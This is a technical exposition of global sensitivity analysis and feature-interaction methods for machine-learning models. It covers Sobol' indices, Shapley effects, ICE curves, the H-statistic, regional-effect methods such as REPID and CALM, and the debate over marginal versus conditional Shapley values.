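*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) describes first-order indices as useful for ranking inputs by how much of the output's variance they cause, and total-order indices as useful for identifying inputs that an engineer can hold constant. An input with a total-order index near zero hardly matters, even in combination with others.

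The usual way to estimate these indices will look familiar. As *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) explains, it pairs a random point with a hybrid point that shares some of its components. For the total-order index of input i, the program creates two tables of random inputs, A and B, with N rows each. It then makes a copy of A that takes column i from B. Michiel Jansen's 1999 estimator is half the average squared difference between the predictions for A and for the modified copy, divided by the variance of the predictions:

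(1/2N) Σ [f(A) − f(A with column i from B)]² / Var(f)

The numerator is half the pooled variance of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampled differences. So when they calculate the grey line from the samples, they use Jansen's estimator without the factor of one half or the division by the total variance. Estimating T_i for all n features this way takes N(n + 1) predictions.

Puy and colleagues compared Jansen's formula with seven others. They randomly varied the test function, the number of inputs (3 to 100), the number of model runs (10 to 1,000), the input distributions and the sampling method, because the results of earlier comparisons had depended heavily on the choice of test problem. Jansen's formula was among the three most accurate, both for ranking the inputs and for estimating the indices. Janon and Monod's formula also did well in both tasks, as did Razavi and Gupta's in ranking and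 Azzini and Rosati's in estimating the indices.

*Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) also recommends Jansen's estimator, on theoretical grounds. The estimator is asymptotically efficient, never negative, and zero if the true index is zero. It is zero in that case because every squared difference is zero for an input that the model ignores, such as x4. The R package *sensobol* (2021) uses Jansen's formula by default for total-order indices.

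### Shapley effects

A feature's share of the variance of the predictions can also be a Shapley value. In this game the players are again the features, but the value of a group is the variance it explains, Var(E[f | the features in the group]), instead of the change in one prediction. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give the result for independent features, which Owen proved in 2014. Feature i receives

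Σ σ_u²/|u|, summed over the groups u that contain feature i.

If the features join in random order, each member of u is equally likely to join last. The variance σ_u² is added only when the last member joins, so each member receives 1/|u| of it on average. Other researchers later named these shares Shapley effects.

Shapley effects differ from the variance of the Shapley values, which divides each variance component by |u|² instead of |u|. In the running example, the Shapley effects of x1, x2, x3 and x4 are 1/18, 1/18, 1/3 and 0, which add up to the variance of the predictions, 4/9. The variances of the contributions are 1/36, 1/36, 1/3 and 0, which add up to 7/18. The importance in the 2018 chapter therefore does not divide the variance of the predictions among the features, even though it comes from Shapley values.

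In their 2018 chapter, Štrumbelj and Kononenko relate their importance measure to LMG, a method for linear regression named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. LMG adds the features to a regression one at a time and credits each with the resulting increase in explained variance, averaged over all orders. Grömping (2007) reports in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* that researchers reinvented the method several times, and that Lipovetsky and Conklin arrived at it in 2001 through the Shapley value. For a linear model with independent features, LMG, the Shapley effect and the variance of the contributions all equal the feature's variance times its squared coefficient, β_i². When features interact, the counterpart of LMG is the Shapley effect.

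They also compare their measure with the built-in importance of random forests. One version measures how much the prediction error rises when a feature's values are shuffled. If the model matches the true average outcome for each instance, the mean squared error rises by 2T_i on average. Shuffling importance is therefore closer to the pooled deviation in the 2013 definition than to the Shapley deviation in the 2018 one.

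For independent features, the variances always have the same order:

V_i ≤ Σ σ_u²/|u|² ≤ Σ σ_u²/|u| ≤ T_i

All four are equal if feature i has no interactions, so comparing V_i with any of the other three would detect interactions, but T_i gives the largest gap. The variance of the contributions includes only a quarter of the variance from an interaction between two features and a ninth of the variance from one between three, which makes weak interactions harder to distinguish from noise.

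*Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) concludes that Shapley effects need to be calculated only when the gap between the first-order effect V_i and the total effect T_i is large or the inputs are dependent. Otherwise, V_i and T_i already give a close estimate of the Shapley effects. If all interactions are between pairs, the Shapley effect is halfway between V_i and T_i.

The same paper offers a test for interactions among three or more features. If the first-order and total-order indices of all features add up to 2, the model has none. In the running example, the sum is 0.75 + 1.25 = 2. For the perfect model of the three-condition rule, it is about 2.08. The excess of 0.08 is the share of the variance that comes from the interaction among all three conditions.

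### Deviations of single curves

In 2018, Greenwell and colleagues proposed measuring a feature's importance by the standard deviation of its partial dependence curve. For independent features this measure equals √V_i, so x1 in the running example has an importance of zero, the same as x4.

In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) address this by taking standard deviations before averaging over rows. For each row, they plot the prediction as feature i varies and the other features stay fixed, then calculate the standard deviation of that curve. The average of these standard deviations is their importance measure, and the spread of the standard deviations across rows indicates how strongly the feature interacts with others. Both measures are in the units of the prediction and need the same model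 evaluations as a partial dependence curve.

In the running example, the curve for x1 in a given row has a standard deviation of |x2|/√3. The average over rows is 0.289 and the spread is 0.167. Each number can miss an interaction, as the last two rows of this table show:

| Model and feature | √V_i | Average of the row deviations | Spread of the row deviations | √(T_i − V_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
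| x1·x2 + x3, feature x1 | 0 | 0.289 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| x1·x2 + x3, feature x3 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0 | 0 |
| sign(x1)·x2, feature x2 | 0 | 0.577 | 0 | 0.577 |
| x1·(2 + x2), feature x1 | 1.155 | 1.155 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

In the third row, the effect of x2 changes sign with x1 but not size, so the spread is zero. In the fourth row, x2 makes the effect of x1 stronger or weaker without changing its direction, so the average of the row deviations equals √V_i. Each measure therefore detects an interaction that the other misses. The square of the average plus the square of the spread always equals T_i, and subtracting V_i from T_i gives the variance due to interactions.

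Palar and colleagues prove for several classes of functions that the average of the row deviations is at least √V_i. The inequality holds for any model with independent features, because the standard deviation of an average of curves cannot exceed the average of their standard deviations. They tested their measures on an analytical function, a wind-turbine fatigue problem and an aerofoil, and concluded that these measures were more informative than the deviation of the partial dependence curve. They also propose correlating each row's curve with the mean curve to detect changes of direction. This does not work when the mean curve is flat, so they leave out features whose √V_i is less than 0.5% of the average row deviation. This rule would exclude x2 in the third row of the table, but the ratio alone would show that its effect consists of interactions.

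The last column of the table is the square root of the average H_i(q)². *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses this quantity under the name feature-level heterogeneity. The paper introduces models that give a feature several curves, each for a different region of the data. The training algorithm considers extra curves only for features whose heterogeneity is at least the median, and it chooses the regions to keep the heterogeneity within them low. Under certain assumptions, such a model's error in imitating a black box is at most n times the sum of the features' average squared heterogeneities within their regions, where n is the number of features.

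In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) argue that any method for measuring feature importance should provide both a main and a total effect. The total effect should never be smaller than the main effect, and the two should be equal only if the model is additive in the feature. V_i and T_i meet these requirements when the features are independent. For correlated features, Zhu and Apley add up small changes in the prediction along paths that stay close to the data. This gives a collection of curves for each feature, and the variance of that collection is the total effect.

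## Finding the interactions that a mean curve hides

In the running example, f = x1·x2 + x3 with an unused x4, the gap between T_1 and V_1 shows that x1 interacts with another feature, but not that the feature is x2. Palar and colleagues note that their own measure, the spread of the row deviations, has the same limit. To find the partner, an analyst can draw a separate curve for every row and colour the curves by another feature, calculate an interaction measure for each pair of features, or divide the rows into groups and see which grouping reduces the spread.

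### One curve per row

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for a single row changes when only feature i varies. These are the curves that Palar and colleagues measure. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing them for all rows in one plot in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. The mean contribution curve is the average of the ICE curves minus the average prediction.

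If feature i has no interactions, the ICE curves are parallel, because the other features can only move a row's curve up or down. In the running example, every curve for x3 is a line with a slope of 1. The curve for x1 is the line q·x2 + x3, whose slope is x2 and so varies from row to row between −1 and 1. If the analyst colours the x1 lines by x2, the slope rises steadily with the colour, whereas colouring them by x3 shows no pattern in the slopes.

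Differences in height can make the curves' slopes hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also subtract each curve's value at one reference point, usually the feature's lowest or highest value. The choice of point affects where the curves seem to diverge. With the reference point at x1 = −1, the standard deviation across the curves is 0 at x1 = −1 and 1.155 at x1 = 1, although the interaction is equally strong at both ends. Subtracting each curve's average over the grid avoids this and gives the curves q·x2, whose standard deviation is the heterogeneity H_1(q) = 0.577|q|.

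Another option is to plot the slopes of the curves. Goldstein and colleagues trained a boosted tree model on simulated data in which the sign of x3 determines whether the prediction rises or falls with x2. The slopes of the x3 curves differed between rows only where x3 was between about −0.025 and 0.025, which showed that the threshold was at zero.

They also modelled a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The mean curve for treatment was flat, as if the two worked equally well. For individual patients, the predicted difference ranged from −3 to +3 points on a depression scale, almost a fifth of the range of scores in the data. Colouring the curves by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

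When colouring the curves, the analyst has to try one candidate feature at a time and judge the pattern by eye. If a feature interacts with several others, colouring by any one of them does not separate the curves cleanly.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, measure the interaction between two features with a single number. Let ψ_jk be the mean contribution of a pair, which is the average prediction when both features are set to given values, minus the overall average. If the two features do not interact, ψ_jk is the sum of the two mean curves, ψ_j + ψ_k. The H-statistic measures how far it departs from that sum over the rows of the data:

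H_jk² = Σ [ψ_jk − ψ_j − ψ_k]² / Σ ψ_jk²

A second version tests one feature against all the others together:

H_j² = Σ [f − E[f] − ψ_j − ψ_−j]² / Σ [f − E[f]]²

Here ψ_−j is the mean contribution of all features except j. When the features are independent, the numerator contains only the interactions that involve feature j, so H_j² equals (T_j − V_j)/Var(f), the difference between the total-order and first-order Sobol' indices. An analyst who has already estimated T_j and V_j needs no further predictions to compute it. In the running example, H_j² is 25% for x1 and x2 and 0% for x3 and x4.

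For the pair x1 and x2, H_12² is 100%, because both mean curves are flat and the whole joint effect is interaction. For x1 and x3, it is 0%. For x1 and x4, the formula divides zero by zero, which a program should report as no interaction.

If each of the N rows is used both as a point to evaluate and as a background row, each pair of features takes N² predictions. With 200 rows and 20 features, that is 7.6 million predictions for 190 pairs. Friedman and Popescu therefore calculate H_j² first and look for partners only for the features it identifies as interacting.

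The H-statistic for a pair also depends on the features' main effects, because the denominator includes them. In the model x1·x2 + x3·x4 + x3, the two products are equally strong, but H² is 100% for the first pair and 25% for the second. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) proved in *REPID* that this dependence is general and demonstrated it in simulations. In one simulation, the H-statistic was close to 1 for a feature's interactions with two others, although one interaction was twice as strong as the other.

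Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of all the predictions instead, which gives 20% for both pairs in this model. For independent features, the result is the second-order Sobol' index, which Palar and colleagues recommend for measuring pairwise interactions. This ratio is better for ranking interactions by how much they matter to the model.

### Pairwise Shapley values and the equal split

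The H-statistic describes a whole data set. Pairwise Shapley interaction values, introduced for SHAP in 2018, describe a single prediction:

Φ_jk(x) = Σ w(Q) · [Δ(Q ∪ {j, k}) − Δ(Q ∪ {j}) − Δ(Q ∪ {k}) + Δ(Q)], with w(Q) = |Q|! (n − |Q| − 2)! / (2(n − 1)!)

The sum runs over all groups Q that contain neither feature. The bracket is how far the two values together shift the average prediction beyond the sum of their separate shifts. The weights add up to 1/2, so Φ_jk and Φ_kj each get half of the interaction. Subtracting all of feature j's pairwise values from its contribution gives its main effect, Φ_jj.

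In the running example, the bracket for x1 and x2 is x1·x2 for every Q, so Φ_12 and Φ_21 are both x1·x2/2. At (0.8, 0.5, −0.3, 0.9), each is 0.2. The contribution of x1 is also 0.2, so its main effect is 0, which matches its flat mean curve.

To rank feature j's interaction partners over a whole data set, Herbinger and colleagues sum the absolute values of Φ_jk over the rows for each partner k and divide by the total for all partners. Main effects do not change this ranking.

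The ordinary Shapley value also divides each interaction equally among its features, so a feature's contribution includes half of each of its pairwise interactions and a third of each of its three-way interactions.

This matters when reading a dependence plot, the SHAP term for a scatter plot of a feature's Shapley values against its own values. For x1, the points at q have a standard deviation of 0.289|q|, half that of the centred ICE curves. If all of a feature's interactions involved three features, the dependence plot would show only a third of their spread. Interactions in the same model can therefore look quite different in strength on a dependence plot and an ICE plot.

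### Splitting the rows into regions

Instead of measuring every pair, REPID looks for the conditions under which a feature's effect changes. To explain feature i, it works as follows:

1. Draw an ICE curve for every row and subtract each curve's own average.
2. For every other feature and every possible threshold, divide the rows into two groups.
3. In each group, add up the squared distances between the curves and the group's mean curve over all grid values.
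4. Keep the split with the smallest total, then repeat within each group.

Since the curves are centred, the distances reflect only interactions with feature i. A split on x3 or x4 does nothing for x1 in the running example, apart from sampling noise. Splitting at x2 = 0 replaces the flat mean curve with a line of slope +1/2 where x2 is positive and a line of slope −1/2 where x2 is negative. Further splits continue to reduce the heterogeneity:

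| Equal regions of x2 | Slopes of x1's mean curves | H_1(q) within a region | Interaction variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.577\|q\| | 100% |
| 2 | ±1/2 | 0.289\|q\| | 25% |
| 4 | ±1/4, ±3/4 | 0.144\|q\| | 6% |
| 8 | ±1/8 to ±7/8 | 0.072\|q\| | 2% |

The share of the original variance that a split removes measures the interaction with the feature used for the split. Herbinger and colleagues tested this on 500 simulated rows in which the slope of x2 depended strongly on x3 and more weakly on x1. They trained a random forest and applied REPID to the forest. It split first on x3, which removed 83.5% of the variance, and then on x1, which removed another 14%.

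Real interactions can involve several features at once. In a random forest trained on Titanic passengers, splits on sex, class, fare and port of embarkation removed 64% of the variance around the mean curve for age. The resulting curves showed that predicted survival dropped steeply from birth to age 20 to 30 for men in the lower classes, but hardly changed with age for women in the upper classes.

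REPID builds a separate set of regions for each feature. Herbinger and colleagues later generalised it in GADGET, which can find one set of regions for several features by adding up their heterogeneity. GADGET also works with Shapley values and with accumulated local effects, a type of curve designed for correlated features. Herbinger and colleagues trained a neural network on data in which the effect of x1 was +3 or −3 depending on the sign of x3. The mean curve for x1 was nearly flat, and a single split at x3 ≈ 0 removed almost all the heterogeneity.

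When features share the same regions, a split can lower a feature's heterogeneity without revealing its effect. In the running example, a split at x2 = 0 lowers the heterogeneity of both x1 and x2, but x2's falls only because each region covers half of its range. The mean curve for x2 is still flat in both regions, since x1 still takes positive and negative values. A split on x1 is needed to show the effect of x2.

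With Shapley values, the slopes also depend on whether the analyst recomputes the values after the split. Splitting the existing x1 scatter plot at x2 = 0 gives two groups whose averages have slopes of ±1/4. Recomputing the values against background rows from the same region gives the full slopes of ±1/2.

### Building a model from regional curves

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* describes CALMs, models that can give a feature several curves. A CALM makes a prediction by adding up the values from the one curve per feature that applies to the row. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

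Training starts with a black box, by default a boosted tree model. For the more heterogeneous features, the algorithm grows trees like REPID's with at most two levels of splits. If x1 and x2 interact, the tree for x1 splits on x2 and the tree for x2 splits on x1, but one of these trees is enough to capture the interaction. The algorithm therefore adds trees one at a time and stops when the next one would increase the explained variance of the black box's predictions by less than one percentage point. It then fits the curves to the original data.

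The experiments compared CALMs with additive models and with models that add surfaces for pairs of features. The first three tests used artificial targets with three independent features, and the table gives the share of variance each model explained:

| Interaction in the target | Additive model | With pairwise surfaces | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sign of one feature changes another's curve | 73% | 98% | 99% |
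| the signs of two features change a third's curve | 48% | 71% | 99% |
| a smooth interaction between two features | 53% | 97% | 96% |

The first two targets have exactly the structure that a CALM assumes. On 24 real data sets, CALMs were never clearly worse than the additive models. Compared with the main pairwise model, they did better on one data set, about the same on 12 and worse on 11. They closed a median of 37% of the gap between the additive model and boosted trees in regression and 31% in classification. They needed about eight extra curves on average, while the pairwise model needed about 15 surfaces. This is a reasonable trade for an analyst who wants readable curves, but regional curves clearly leave out part of what the black box learned.

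Regional curves also introduce jumps. If x1 has one curve for positive x2 and another for negative x2, moving x2 across zero at x1 = 0.8 makes the prediction jump from −0.4 to 0.4, even though the running example changes smoothly there. The curve for x2 does not show this jump, so CALM plots mark such points with a dotted line and an arrow for the direction.

### Fitting smooth curves to local effects

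Dividing the rows into regions suits interactions that switch at a threshold. For smooth interactions, *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) models the variation in a feature's effect directly. The method splits the feature's range into intervals. For each row in an interval, it calculates the local effect by moving the feature from the interval's lower end to its upper end and dividing the change in the prediction by the interval's width. It then fits an additive model that predicts the local effects from the other features.

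In the running example, the local effect of x1 is x2 in every interval, so the fitted curve for x2 is a rising line and the curves for x3 and x4 are flat. A curve that is the same in all intervals indicates that the interaction is linear in x1. If the curves have the same shape but different heights, the interaction is a product of a function of x1 and a function of its partner. Otherwise the interaction has a more complex form, and SAILS draws one curve for each interval.

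SAILS detects interaction partners by testing whether each fitted curve differs from zero, combining the p-values across intervals and correcting for the number of features. Heiß and colleagues treat the result as a rule of thumb because local effects are computed directly from the model and lack the random noise that such tests assume.

SAILS was tested on 30 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 rows and nine features, of which five interacted with x1 and three were irrelevant. It was applied to the true function, so the results do not include a trained model's errors. With independent features and only pairwise interactions, SAILS found all the features that interacted with x1, with very few false alarms, and classified every interaction correctly. Adding three-way interactions made detection only slightly worse, but SAILS could no longer recognise product interactions.

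Heiß and colleagues also applied SAILS to a boosted tree model of hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco. Solar radiation interacted with all six other features, and none of the interactions had a simple form. In one, low radiation raised predicted use during the day, plausibly because people turn on the lights. The combined p-values were all below one in a billion. With thousands of rows and no noise, even a weak interaction can produce such a value, so the test is a poor measure of an interaction's size.

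### Interactions among three or more features

For the model x1·x2·x3, with features uniform on [−1, 1], every mean curve and every pairwise joint effect is flat, so H_jk² is undefined (0/0) for all three pairs. The ICE curves for x1 still have different slopes, equal to x2·x3, and H_1² is 100%.

Regional methods can also miss such an interaction. Splitting the rows on x2 alone leaves the average slope at zero in both groups, because x3 is as often positive as negative. The heterogeneity does not fall, so a tree that requires each split to reduce it stops there. Splitting on the signs of both x2 and x3 would give slopes of ±1/4 and remove 56% of the variance, but REPID, GADGET and CALM choose one split at a time. Herbinger and colleagues prove that GADGET removes all heterogeneity after enough splits, but in this model it has to keep splitting even though the first split gains nothing.

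Pairwise Shapley values spread the three-way interaction over main effects and pairwise terms. At (1, 1, 1), each of the six pairwise values is 1/4 and each main effect is −1/6, although the model has no main effects or pairwise interactions.

Friedman and Popescu extend the H-statistic to three features:

H_jkl² = Σ [ψ_jkl − ψ_jk − ψ_jl − ψ_kl + ψ_j + ψ_k + ψ_l]² / Σ ψ_jkl²

"Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles" tests its H-statistic on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 features, only eight of which matter. The statistic correctly identifies an interaction among x1, x2 and x3 and a separate one between x4 and x5. But the paper looks for triples only among features that already interact in pairs. That search would miss a pure product x1·x2·x3 of independent features centred on zero, because no two of them interact when the third is averaged out. Checking every triple soon takes too many predictions,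 since 20 features form 1,140 triples.

Measuring how much of the model's variation an additive stand-in misses takes less computation. The R package midr from Asashiba and colleagues can also add pairwise terms to its additive stand-in. If the features are independent, the variation still missing comes from interactions among three or more features, apart from any fitting error. For a perfect model of the earlier rule with three thresholds, the pairwise terms reduce the share of variation missed, called the uninterpreted variation ratio, from 44% to about 8%, but this ratio doesn't identify the features involved in the remaining interactions.

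### Splits that only fit noise

A tree can always find a split that lowers the spread a little. In the running example's three rows, (−0.4, 0.8, 0.2), (0.6, −0.5, −0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), splitting on x2 between −0.5 and 0.3 removes 85% of the variance of x1's curves. Splitting on x3 between −0.1 and 0.2 separates the same row, so it removes just as much, even though x3 does not interact with x1.

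More rows reduce this problem. In a group of m rows, splitting on an irrelevant feature at a threshold fixed in advance removes 1/(m − 1) of the variance on average, which is 0.5% for 200 rows and 5% for 20. The tree removes more than that because it tries many thresholds and keeps the best. The problem is worst in small groups deep in the tree. REPID lets the user limit the depth and the minimum group size, and require each split to achieve at least a set fraction of the previous split's gain. A more direct test is to draw new background rows and check whether the same split still lowers the spread.

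New rows do not help if the model has learned an interaction from noise in its training data. To check for this, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model to the data, shuffle its errors among the rows and add them back to its predictions, which produces data with no interactions. They train the original type of model on such data ten times to see how large the H-statistic becomes by chance.

Goldstein and colleagues use the same idea for plots. They hide the real ICE plot among 19 plots from models trained on data without interactions and ask a viewer to pick it out. If the real plot is no different from the others, the viewer has a 5% chance of choosing it. The plot for treatment in the depression trial stood out clearly. In a neural network that rated 5,000 white wines, the curves for acidity appeared to depend on alcohol content, but the plot was easy to confuse with one of the others.

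The CALM experiments give some evidence on how stable the splits are. They refitted the models on five overlapping subsets of each data set, each with 80% of the rows. For 71% of the 376 features, all five fits produced exactly the same tree, and for 81% at least four did. Features with no split in any fit count as agreement, so agreement could be lower among features that do have splits. When a rule appeared in at least three fits, its threshold typically varied by only 0.08 standard deviations of the feature.

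## Checking what dependent features do to the curves

Every curve so far changes one feature and leaves the others unchanged, so if the features in the data depend on one another, part of the curve reflects the model's predictions for rows that could not exist. Neither new background rows nor retraining helps with this.

### Where the calculation assumes independence

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling algorithm for a single prediction relies on independent features because it fills in the missing values from background rows regardless of the known values. Their short formula for the mean contribution curve, ψ_i(q) = E[f(X with X_i = q)] − E[f(X)], also relies on independence.

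A small example shows the size of the error. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every row and uniform on [−1, 1], and compare two models:

f(x1, x2) = x1

g(x1, x2) = x1 + 5(x1 − x2)²

The models make the same prediction for every real row, so we can't tell them apart using training or test data from this source, but their curves for x1 are very different. For f, the curve is q. For g, setting x1 to q gives an average prediction of q + 5(q² + 1/3). The average prediction over real rows is 0, so the curve is q + 5q² + 5/3. At q = 1 its height is 7.67, although no real row has a prediction above 1. The curve is also positive everywhere, as if every value of x1 raised the prediction above average.

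The error enters in two steps:

| Curve of x1 for model g | Formula | Height at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| average contribution over real instances with x1 = q | q | 0.5 |
| average over all instances, with x1 overwritten by q | q + 5q² | 1.75 |
| short formula | q + 5q² + 5/3 | 3.42 |

The contributions here come from the sampling algorithm with whole rows as the background. The algorithm queries g on unrealistic rows, but the first row of the table happens to be correct because the quadratic terms from the two feature orders cancel. In the model x1 + 5(x1 − x2)³, which also equals x1 on every real row, the cubic terms add up instead. At x1 = x2 = 1 the prediction is 1, and the contributions are 11 and −10.

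Drawing the background columns separately is worse for g. The average prediction becomes 10/3, and the contributions at (0.5, 0.5) are −1.17 and −1.67. They add up correctly to 0.5 − 10/3, but the average includes predictions for rows that never occur.

### Predictions where the model saw no data

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates the problem with 200 points scattered closely around the line x2 = x1. To compute the partial dependence curve at x1 = 0.3, a program pairs 0.3 with all 200 values of x2, although real rows with x1 near 0.3 also have x2 near 0.3. A simple formula of the right form might still predict sensibly for pairs where x2 is far from 0.3. A flexible model such as a regression tree has no training data near those pairs, so its predictions there depend on how that type of model extrapolates.

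Features can be dependent without being correlated. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a data set in which an analyst has added a third feature, X3 = X1·X2, to two independent ones. X3 is uncorrelated with either of them, yet almost any hybrid with X3 from another row violates that equation.

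They also describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 by building models that discriminated on a protected feature for real people but behaved differently on the hybrids that Kernel SHAP generates. The explanations made the models look fair. The pair f and g works the same way, since whoever writes the model can freely choose its predictions away from the data.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's tests include a data set with redundant features. The class follows the same three-threshold rule as before, but A4 and A5 are exact copies of A1 and A2. For one instance, the neural network's contributions were split between both copies of each feature, while the bagged trees' contributions went to only one copy. They reasonably read this as a difference in what the two models had learned. But the split between A1 and A4 depends on predictions for rows where the two differ, and the training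 data contain no such rows.

### A check that costs no extra predictions

An analyst can often detect the problem by averaging the curve over the feature's values in the data. This average equals the mean prediction for hybrid rows minus the mean prediction for real rows, where a hybrid row combines one row's value of feature i with another row's remaining values. If feature i is independent of the others, hybrid and real rows have the same distribution, so the average is zero. For model g, the average is 5/3 + 5/3 = 10/3.

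The check uses the predictions that the program has already made for the curve:

1. Use the feature's observed values, or evenly spaced quantiles of them, as the grid.
2. For each background row, average its predictions over the grid and subtract its original prediction.
3. Average these gaps over the rows.
4. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by √m, where m is the number of rows, to get an approximate standard error.

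In the running example x1·x2 + x3, with 200 rows and independent features, the average contribution of x1 would typically be about 0.02 away from zero by chance. If x1 and x2 are equal instead, the curve for x1 is a flat line at −1/3, so the average is also −1/3. Taken literally, the line means that every value of x1 lowers the prediction by 1/3.

The analyst has to run this check before centring the curve. Subtracting the curve's own average, as many plots do, removes the evidence.

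A nonzero average requires both dependent features and an interaction in the model, so an additive model always passes this check. Each of its terms involves a single feature, so recombining rows leaves the average of every term, and therefore of the sum, unchanged. Its curves also describe the formula correctly whatever the dependence, since ψ_i(q) = f_i(q) − E[f_i(X_i)] always holds for an additive model. However, the data may not support that formula over another. The additive model 6x1 − 5x2 also equals x1 on every real row, where x1 = x2. Its curves are 6q and −5q, but the data gave no reason to prefer this formula to x1.

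A model with interactions can also pass this check when its curves are wrong. For x1 + 5(x1 − x2)³, the curve is 6q + 5q³, which averages to zero because the errors at positive and negative q cancel. A large average is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a small one is only weak evidence that the curves are right.

### Drawing the missing features conditionally

Conditional Shapley values, which draw the missing features given the known ones, avoid such hybrids. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, noticed that Kernel SHAP needs independence in only one step, where it draws the missing values without regard to the known ones. They kept the rest of the method and replaced that step in four ways:

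- Assume that the features have a joint normal distribution. The distribution of the missing features given the known ones then has an exact formula, based on the means and covariances in the training data.
- Use a Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the normal formula only for the dependence between features.
- Take the missing values from training rows, with more weight on rows whose known features are close to those of the instance.
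- Use the weighted rows when only a few features are known, and one of the normal methods otherwise.

The third method's bandwidth determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. A very large bandwidth gives all rows equal weight, which makes the method the same as ordinary Kernel SHAP.

In one test, Aas and colleagues fitted a linear model to three normally distributed features. Ordinary Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every other method had a smaller error once the correlation exceeded 0.05. They measured error against the exact conditional contributions, so the test shows that their estimators estimate these contributions well, but it can't show whether conditional contributions are the right ones to estimate.

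The simplest case already shows why people disagree about the target. Take f = x1, with two normal features that have mean 0, equal variances and correlation ρ. Given x2 alone, the expected value of x1 is ρ·x2, so

| Known values | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x1 | x1 |
| x2 | ρ·x2 |
| both | x1 |

x2 changes the average prediction by ρ·x2 if it comes first in the order and by 0 if it comes second. Its contribution is therefore ρ·x2/2, although the model ignores x2, and x1 receives the remaining x1 − ρ·x2/2. With ρ = 0.8 at the instance (1, 1.5), x2 receives 0.6 and x1 receives 0.4.

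The mean curves change as well. The mean contribution over instances where the feature equals q is (1 − ρ²/2)·q for x1 and ρ·q/2 for x2. With ρ = 0.8, the slopes are 0.68 and 0.4, compared with 1 and 0 for the marginal version.

### Which version is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is correct in principle, and not just an approximation that is easier to compute. They distinguish a person's or object's true features from the inputs that someone feeds into the program. Normally the two are equal, but anyone can type in a different value. To ask what an input does is to ask what happens when someone sets it, and setting one input leaves the others with their usual joint distribution. In the notation of causal inference, where do(·) means setting a value instead of observing it,

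E[Y | do(X_Q = x_Q)] = E[f(x_Q, X_rest)].

The right-hand side is the marginal average. The argument doesn't require knowing how the features affect one another in the world, because its only causal claim is that a program's inputs cause its output. Janzing and colleagues therefore think Aas and colleagues tried to correct something that was not wrong.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, raise a different objection to the conditional version. The dummy property from game theory still holds for Δ, but a feature the model ignores can receive a nonzero contribution. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven still received nonzero conditional contributions. In a fairness audit, such a result could wrongly suggest that a model uses a forbidden feature.

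They also found that the conditional version behaves badly if the analyst averages only over training rows that exactly match the instance's known values. Suppose no other row shares any of the instance's values, which is typical of continuous features. Knowing a single value then identifies the row, so the first feature in the order receives the whole difference between the instance's prediction and the average prediction. Over all orders, every feature gets an equal share, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data is enough to cause this. Averaging over nearby rows avoids the problem, but Sundararajan and Najmi saw the contributions change with the amount of smoothing and found no clear way to choose that amount. The methods of Aas and colleagues smooth more carefully but also require the user to make choices.

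As a remedy, Sundararajan and Najmi propose comparing the instance with a single reference instance. Features the model doesn't use then receive a contribution of zero, but the model still predicts on mixtures of the instance and the reference, which can be as unrealistic as any other mixture.

Defenders of the conditional version reply that predictions for impossible rows are poor evidence about predictions for real ones. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, say that a model's output for such rows has little practical relevance and that the marginal version can be misleading when features are highly dependent. Defenders also argue that credit for an unused feature can be useful. For example, a lender might drop ethnicity from its model but keep a postcode that reveals it. Conditional contributions would expose the connection, while marginal ones would give ethnicity exactly zero.

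In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on the age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not in the model but received a clear conditional contribution because it is related to the features that were. Chen and colleagues concede that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

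Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a catch-22. They object to the marginal version because of the hybrids, and to the conditional version because the analyst must decide which features count as players. In their example, the model is x1 OR x2, and each feature receives 1/8 at (1, 1). If x3, an exact copy of x2, is added to the data, the conditional contributions become 1/12 for each of the three features. The contribution of x1 falls by a third, even though the model is unchanged and the copy adds no information. The marginal contributions of x1 and x2 stay at 1/8, and x3 receives 0.

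Chen and colleagues reject the conclusion that Shapley values are therefore unsuitable. They think each version answers a different question, and they tested this in two settings.

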